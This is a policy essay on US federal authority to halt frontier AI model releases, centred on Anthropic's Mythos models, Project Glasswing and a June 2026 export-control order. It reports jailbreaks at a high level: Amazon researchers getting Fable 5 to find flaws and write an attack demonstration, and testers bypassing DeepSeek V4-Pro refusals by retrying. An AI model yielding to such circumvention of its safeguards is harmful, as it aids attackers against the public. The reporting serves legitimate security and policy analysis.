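# A lasting federal law for the release of frontier AI models

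## Who can stop the release of a frontier model today

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones, and each company decides when to release its own. No federal statute governs that decision, and Congress has never settled which official may stop a release, on what grounds, for how long, or where the company could appeal. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to stop one release and delayed another by asking the developer to wait.

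### From internal use to open weights

Inspectors can test most products against their intended use, but frontier models have no particular intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompt, the tools it can reach and the software around it. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software helps both the engineer who wants to fix it and the criminal who wants to exploit it.

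A legal definition also needs a test that a company can apply before it starts work. Bills often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26. A developer can estimate its compute in advance, and small firms fall far below the threshold. But the threshold stays fixed as the field advances, and a count of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a bill text from June, would instead give officials 180 days to publish a definition based on the characteristics and capabilities of systems that matter for national or economic security, and would let them update it later.

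Release usually happens in stages. At first, only the developer's staff and software use a new model, and the developer can stop this internal use by switching the model off. Internal use still carries some risk, since a thief can copy the model and a model with internet access can act on other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict even internal use in an emergency.

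In a limited preview, the developer opens the model to a small, named group of users, who may be looking for weaknesses to repair before everyone else gets access. The developer can close those accounts at any time, but it cannot take back what the users have already learned or made with the model.

General access opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. The model still runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it within hours. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline this way in June 2026, under export controls that reportedly lasted from June 12 to June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Withdrawal stops new use, but code that the model has written stays in circulation, and a rival may already have used the model's answers to train its own.

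Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone who has a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. A later order to the developer cannot retrieve those copies. A law that let officials act only after a model had reached the public would therefore work tolerably for a hosted model, but would come too late for a company that published its weights on the first day.

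### Two ways to be wrong

Under any rule about releases, officials can mistakenly hold back a model that is safe to release or allow one that is not.

When officials hold back a safe model, the developer loses revenue, but most of the loss falls on people who would have used the model and never learn what they missed. They include defenders, such as engineers who would have repaired software with it. Customers may also choose a competitor's model. In August 2026, a group of senators asked the administration whether its approach could encourage the adoption of Chinese or other foreign models, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

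The release of a dangerous model mostly harms people who had no part in the decision, such as patients at a hospital whose systems an attacker shuts down. The developer loses money only to the extent that courts or customers penalize it, so a company deciding alone has reason to give this harm too little weight. An official deciding alone is tempted to give it too much weight, because the public can see a disaster and identify who allowed it, but can't see the benefits it would have received from a model that was never released.

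A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose that p is the chance that a model would do serious harm if released, H is the size of that harm, and B is the benefit lost by holding back a safe model. Holding the model back costs less, on average, when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B ÷ (B + H).

If the harm (H) would be nine times the lost benefit (B), officials should wait whenever the chance of harm is above 10 percent. If it would be 99 times the lost benefit, they should wait whenever the chance is above 1 percent. The stage of release affects H because a developer that can withdraw a hosted model can cut the harm short. It also affects B because a three-week delay sacrifices far less benefit than a ban.

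The probability of harm, p, is hard to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field, and two competent evaluators could reach very different estimates for the same model. A stricter threshold prevents more dangerous releases but causes more needless delays. Only better evidence about the model reduces both errors, which is why much of the argument in Washington is about who gets to run the tests.

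### Where federal power could come from

A statute is the strongest source of authority because it binds everyone within its terms and only another statute can repeal it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a June report from the Congressional Research Service, found that Congress had enacted no broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI. Of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI introduced since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense acts. Congress had still not granted that authority by December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published December 4, described several bills and drafts in circulation and no clear consensus on which ideas could reach a final text.

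An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot place a new duty on a private company unless a statute already gives the president that power. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, keeps within this limit. It directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that, under the order's terms, the framework does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

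An agency rule binds companies if a statute gives the agency authority over the subject. The closest existing authority over model releases is export control. Congress lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technology go abroad, and the department has long treated the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A public AI service has foreign users as soon as it launches. If the department requires a licence to serve them, a company that cannot sort its users by nationality may have to close the model to everyone.

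It is doubtful that Congress meant the export laws to work like this. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, senators ask which legal authorities the administration would invoke to restrict a model. They ask specifically whether officials would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the country, and how that would be consistent with existing law and the June order.

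The government can also rely on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made earlier agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, that gave federal testers access to major new models before and after their public release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

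The federal government can also put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy its products. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over how the department could use the company's models. Such a decision can cost a developer a lot of money, but the company can still sell to everyone else.

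In practice these tools work together, and a request from an official who could impose export controls tomorrow is hard to refuse. For this reason, *License to model* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, calls the June review "not-so 'voluntary'". The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, goes further and describes "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without explicit authority from Congress. That description fits the companies that complied but might not fit one that refused. S&P Global reports that Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but questioned whether the government has the authority to compel the next developer. No court appears to have ruled on that question so far.

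### The office that tests models

The federal government tests AI models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In June 2026 it still lacked "a formal authorization from Congress", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

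An office can operate without such authorization as long as Congress funds it, as CAISI does, but CAISI has no power over release decisions. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to its findings. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline in June, but it played only a peripheral part in that decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers and cabinet members. In April the White House had removed CAISI's newly chosen head after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Parts of this account rest on unnamed sources, but the claim that nobody is legally obliged to listen to CAISI does not.

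The center is also short of money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, and Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million, including a government technology loan. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. It also has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer credits it with more influence across its government, so the American center's weakness is not due solely to its lack of legal powers.

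H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the center a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center would evaluate models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under voluntary agreements with developers, and its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The committee's text denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activity using what the company hands over. That protection makes cooperation safer for developers, but it also means that a worrying test result could not by itself support an order to stop a release.

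The bill would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The bill would let the center hire at most 15 specialists outside the usual civil service rules, and the section would expire five years after enactment. The bill seems to have gone no further by early December 2026, so CAISI still tests models without authorization from Congress.

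### What "durable" means

Federal oversight of frontier models can disappear quickly. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. The order gave nobody the power to block a release. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, ending the reporting requirement after less than fifteen months.

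The AI Diffusion Rule had a firmer legal basis than the executive order but lasted less time. The Commerce Department issued it under the export control laws in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into tiers for the purchase of advanced AI chips. It also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but did not restrict open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying with most of it, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. An ordinary federal regulation takes months to repeal because the agency has to publish a proposal and consider comments. Congress exempted export controls from most of that procedure, so the department could drop the rule about as easily as the president had dropped the order.

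CAISI survived the change of president, but with a new name and mission. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, an advocacy piece from before the renaming, warned that an office created by one administrative decision could have its scope changed or be abolished by another. Obernolte, a Republican, makes a similar case in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. He calls it "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a new agency and argues for a long-term mission.

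A durable framework rests on a statute, so it survives a change of administration. It must also let officials update the technical parts without a new act of Congress. If a law permanently fixed today's compute threshold, it might remain in force for decades, but the threshold might no longer identify frontier models after a few years.

Any such statute now has to get through a divided government. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump favours voluntary measures and has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry. If he vetoed a release law and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override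 him.

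## The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview and the spread of its capabilities

In April 2026, two months before the federal government first intervened in a release, Anthropic decided on its own to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to a small group of organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. The value of such a delay depends on how fast defenders can fix the flaws the model finds and how soon someone else offers an equally capable model.

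### Access for defenders

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected participants to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and try to break into their own systems. They used the model through hosted services, so they never held its weights.

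Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale, AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Before opening models of this class to the public, Anthropic wanted to develop safeguards that could detect and block dangerous answers. As of late May, it believed that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards.

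The group grew quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, describes about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved the members into a program with three tiers of access, which any qualifying security team can apply to join. The program also covers the successor models. The government had briefly forced the first of these, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June.

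### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic reported in its May 22 update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. One of the first flaws found with Mythos Preview was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

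These numbers don't prove that the defenders needed Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organizations. The count exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had paid for a great deal of searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found them one real vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better than its predecessors at writing exploits, but that it was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered. Those improvements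 still save defenders time, because people have to check every report.

Repairs came much more slowly than discoveries. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software on its disclosure dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and it knew of patches for 629. About 63 percent of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that are not real.

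An earlier count gives a rough idea of how long repairs take. On May 22, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, about 60 percent of the flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. Anthropic said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched bugs. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

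Outsiders also had trouble checking the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Instead, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets others confirm later that the details have not changed. But in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that the published records were inconsistent. Almost five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the detailed ledger 202. Among flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck,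 sells competing information about vulnerabilities, but the comparison uses Anthropic's data.

The project probably made important software safer, but it is hard to judge how much safer from the number of flaws found. An official deciding whether to extend a delay would do better to ask how many serious flaws had patches and how many users had installed them.

### The 32-step attack test

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well the model could attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from exploring the first machines to gaining full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for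 Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run company because it had no human defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that its performance against well-defended ones was unknown.

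AISI repeated the test in May with a newer version of Mythos Preview and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI dates both companies' jumps in capability to April, so OpenAI matched Anthropic's original score within weeks.

GPT-5.5 had not necessarily matched the model that Anthropic's partners were using. Epoch AI explains that AISI first tested an early internal version of Mythos Preview, while the partners received a stronger one on April 7. On Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests, the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. The difference between six successes and three is weak evidence by itself of a difference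 in skill, because two equally skilled models with nine successes between them in twenty attempts would differ by three or more over a third of the time. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a harder simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no other model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

No wave of catastrophic attacks followed the release of GPT-5.5, but a few weeks is too short a time to tell whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, as some sceptics thought. Criminals need time to adopt new tools, and the published tests provide little evidence about defended networks. Still, once a rival was selling a model nearly as capable, holding back Mythos Preview protected the public only from the capabilities it had beyond GPT-5.5's.

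### How a capability spreads

OpenAI reached its result without copying Anthropic's model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. One company's restraint does not slow this kind of spread, because another company may produce a better hacking tool while trying to build a better programming assistant. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend.

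A developer can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a limited preview makes it harder, because a few hundred known organizations are easier to monitor than millions of accounts. It also copies only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's answers, so if a hosted model refuses to write exploits, the developer gets few examples to train on.

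AISI and the American testing office, CAISI, jointly found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better at offensive cyber tasks than any earlier open-weight model but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap, though the test results alone cannot confirm how Moonshot trained the model.

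Theft of the weights is the fastest way for the capabilities to spread, because a thief who copies the file has the full model without any training. A limited preview offers little protection against theft, since from the first day the weights are on the servers of the developer and of any cloud company that hosts the model. Only good security at those companies helps prevent it.

The capability spreads furthest when a developer publishes a comparable model's weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that users who retrain the model can then weaken its safeguards, even by accident. They also note that no common standard governs decisions to publish weights, so one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose a tiered system in which a developer may publish weights only after showing that the risks are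 manageable. In AISI's tests of open-weight models, safeguards did little to stop the testers. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

### How far behind the open models are

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that performs about as well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models in general capability by four months on average since January 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months.

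Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project based on a public index, puts it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

For cyber skills, the lag seems to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models and puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On long simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because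 it has only a few of them.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. The newest figure, from an October 16, 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, does not clearly continue that trend. It places GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. The two organizations use different tests, which may explain the change from AISI's figure.

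These lags measure how long open models took to match older systems, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. If open models took the usual 4 to 7 months from April 2026, they would match it between August and November. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend, so open models that stayed on that trend would match it only between March and June 2027. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump.

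### What a hold of one or four months buys

A simple example shows how these numbers fit together. Suppose that a developer gives a new model to selected defenders today and opens it to everyone after a hold of *h* months. The defenders need *P* months to patch the flaws it finds, and somebody publishes comparable open weights after *L* months, whatever the developer does. Suppose also that attackers can get around the hosted model's safeguards as soon as it is generally available. Attackers then gain the capability after *h* months or *L* months, whichever is sooner, and the flaws stay exposed for

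E = max(0, P − min(h, L)) months.

With three months to patch and five months until the open weights arrive, the results are:

| Hold | Attackers gain the capability | Flaws remain exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | immediately | 3 months |
| 1 month | after 1 month | 2 months |
| 4 months | after 4 months | 0 months |

Each of the first three months of the hold removes a month of exposure. The fourth adds no protection, because the defenders have already finished patching, and it delays access by a month for everyone outside the preview. If patching took eight months instead of three, the hold would help only for the first five months, until the open weights were out. Three months of exposure would remain however long the developer waited. In general, a longer hold adds no protection once it reaches *P* or *L*, whichever is smaller.

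The result depends on the assumptions. If the safeguards on the hosted model worked, attackers would have to wait for the open weights in month five, and defenders would be ready by month three without any hold. Better safeguards can therefore replace a hold. But if another company sold an equally capable model with weak safeguards after one month, a four-month hold would provide only one month of protection. GPT-5.5 posed roughly this problem for Anthropic, although it was probably less capable than the partners' version of Mythos Preview. If the open-weight developer depended on distillation, its five months might begin only at general release, so a longer hold would also delay the open weights.

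Three months is probably too optimistic for much open-source software. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May still seem to have been unpatched in November, so open weights would arrive during a hold, well before the repairs were done. The patching time in the formula also has to run until users have installed the fix, because attackers can use a public fix to build an attack. In the October 29 entry on its page about open models, Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Money spent on reviewing reports and distributing updates may protect people more than another month of delay would.

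The formula also counts only the defenders who got early access. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations to need the most advanced tools. A hospital without preview access benefits if its software supplier has it, but the hospital cannot scan its own systems until the model or a comparable one becomes available. A longer hold makes those defenders wait too, which is a reason to keep adding members, as Anthropic did in June.

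### The argument from competition with China

People who favour restraint see the lag as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same capability without safeguards. The measurements support this as long as the developer uses the time. A lag of 4 to 7 months is enough for a company that can patch its own products in a few weeks, but too short for many volunteer-run projects.

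Opponents argue that American restraint helps China. If American companies hold back their best models while Chinese companies publish theirs, users may build their businesses on Chinese models, and the United States may lose influence over the technology that other countries use. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of this thinking. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

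Abiri rejects the argument, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He concludes that giving up safety rules for speed cannot secure a lasting lead. This is a good reply to promises of permanent dominance, but the short lag also weakens the case for long delays, because it limits how much time a delay can provide.

A hold on release reduces the American lead in publicly available models, but it need not reduce the lead in the laboratory, because companies can keep improving their models in the meantime. With a general lag of four months between American models and the best open ones, a one-month hold by every American developer would cut the public lead to about three months, and a four-month hold would eliminate it. The effect is much smaller when only one company holds back a model. Customers who could not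 get Mythos Preview could buy GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's restraint was more likely to send them to another American company than to a Chinese one.

Some customers would choose open-weight models even if American companies released every model on the day it was ready. Users can keep their data to themselves, no supplier can withdraw the models, and they are often much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long network-attack test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models did not get as far. The lags measure only how capable the models are, so it remains unknown how many users American companies lose because of a delay.

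On these figures, competition is a weak argument against delaying a model's release by a few weeks, but a strong one against a delay of many months that binds every American developer. An American order could not stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a comparable model. After that, holding back the American model would deny it to law-abiding users while attackers downloaded the Chinese one. A law that allowed such holds would therefore need a way to end them when comparable weights became public.

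## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to the public on June 9, 2026, two months after it limited the release of Mythos Preview. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to the new models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. The department withdrew the order on June 30. No one had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before, and it is uncertain whether the law allows it.

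### The launch and the letter

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that redirected many requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, and kept customer data for 30 days so it could trace and stop attackers.

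Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who also described a failed attempt to get Anthropic to pause the release.

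Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes its main terms. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before giving Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a "foreign person" anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

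Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the order. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off worldwide. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that AISI, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

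### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The administration feared that hostile actors could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the underlying capabilities, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. According to S&P Global, he told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he identified CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. But CAISI had reportedly played only a minor part in the decision, and the government has not published the evaluation.

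Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could write the same attack demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

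If Anthropic's tests were sound, attackers could do everything in Amazon's report with other models, and shutting down Fable 5 prevented very little harm. But the tests cover only the results in the report, so they do not show whether a more determined user could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks.

Anthropic responds that it deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. It argues that Amazon's technique got the model to answer requests within that margin but did not reach the dangerous capabilities the filters were meant to block. An independent evaluator with the report and access to the model could have checked this claim. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, since it had filed confidentially for a public share offering only weeks earlier.

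The company also warned that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model, because nobody can yet build perfect safeguards. That follows only if the government treats every such jailbreak the same way, and Lutnick had not stated a general standard.

### From the shutdown to the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. Friction eased because co-founder Tom Brown dealt with Lutnick while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept his distance, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

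Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, the original order is harder to defend. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account because the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

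On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list of approved organizations covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI did so.

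Mythos 5 came back online while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than filters. They had also worried about who was on Anthropic's earlier list. Semafor reports a concern that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30. He cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring it back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, but access to Mythos 5 for many of its other partners still depended on talks with the government.

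Anthropic also promised officials early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government tests. The order covered two existing models, but it therefore also helped the government obtain commitments about future ones.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for how severe jailbreaks are, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first. A scale written mainly by developers needs outside review, but with one, both sides could at least have argued about the same question on June 12.

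### Whether the order fit the law

Companies normally learn from published regulations which exports need a licence. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it immediately needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing wider rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in its breadth, because it covered every foreign national.

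Lutnick relied partly on 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. A foreign military's hackers would want a model that finds and exploits software flaws, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gives the finding of risk a factual basis. But the firm knows of no precedent for applying this regulation to every foreign person regardless of country.

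Commerce could reply that a ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, because a hostile intelligence service could open an account through a front company in Canada. This is a reasonable defence of applying the order to customers worldwide, but a poor defence of the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company can identify them.

The other authority was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A frontier model plausibly fits, and this power does not require a link to foreign military intelligence. The difficulty is how the department used it. In a June 18 letter, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in a neighbouring part of the statute (Office of Rep.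 Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that the order had no interagency review and said it needed none. Commerce can argue that interim controls exist for cases that cannot wait, but that argument weakens the longer a control lasts.

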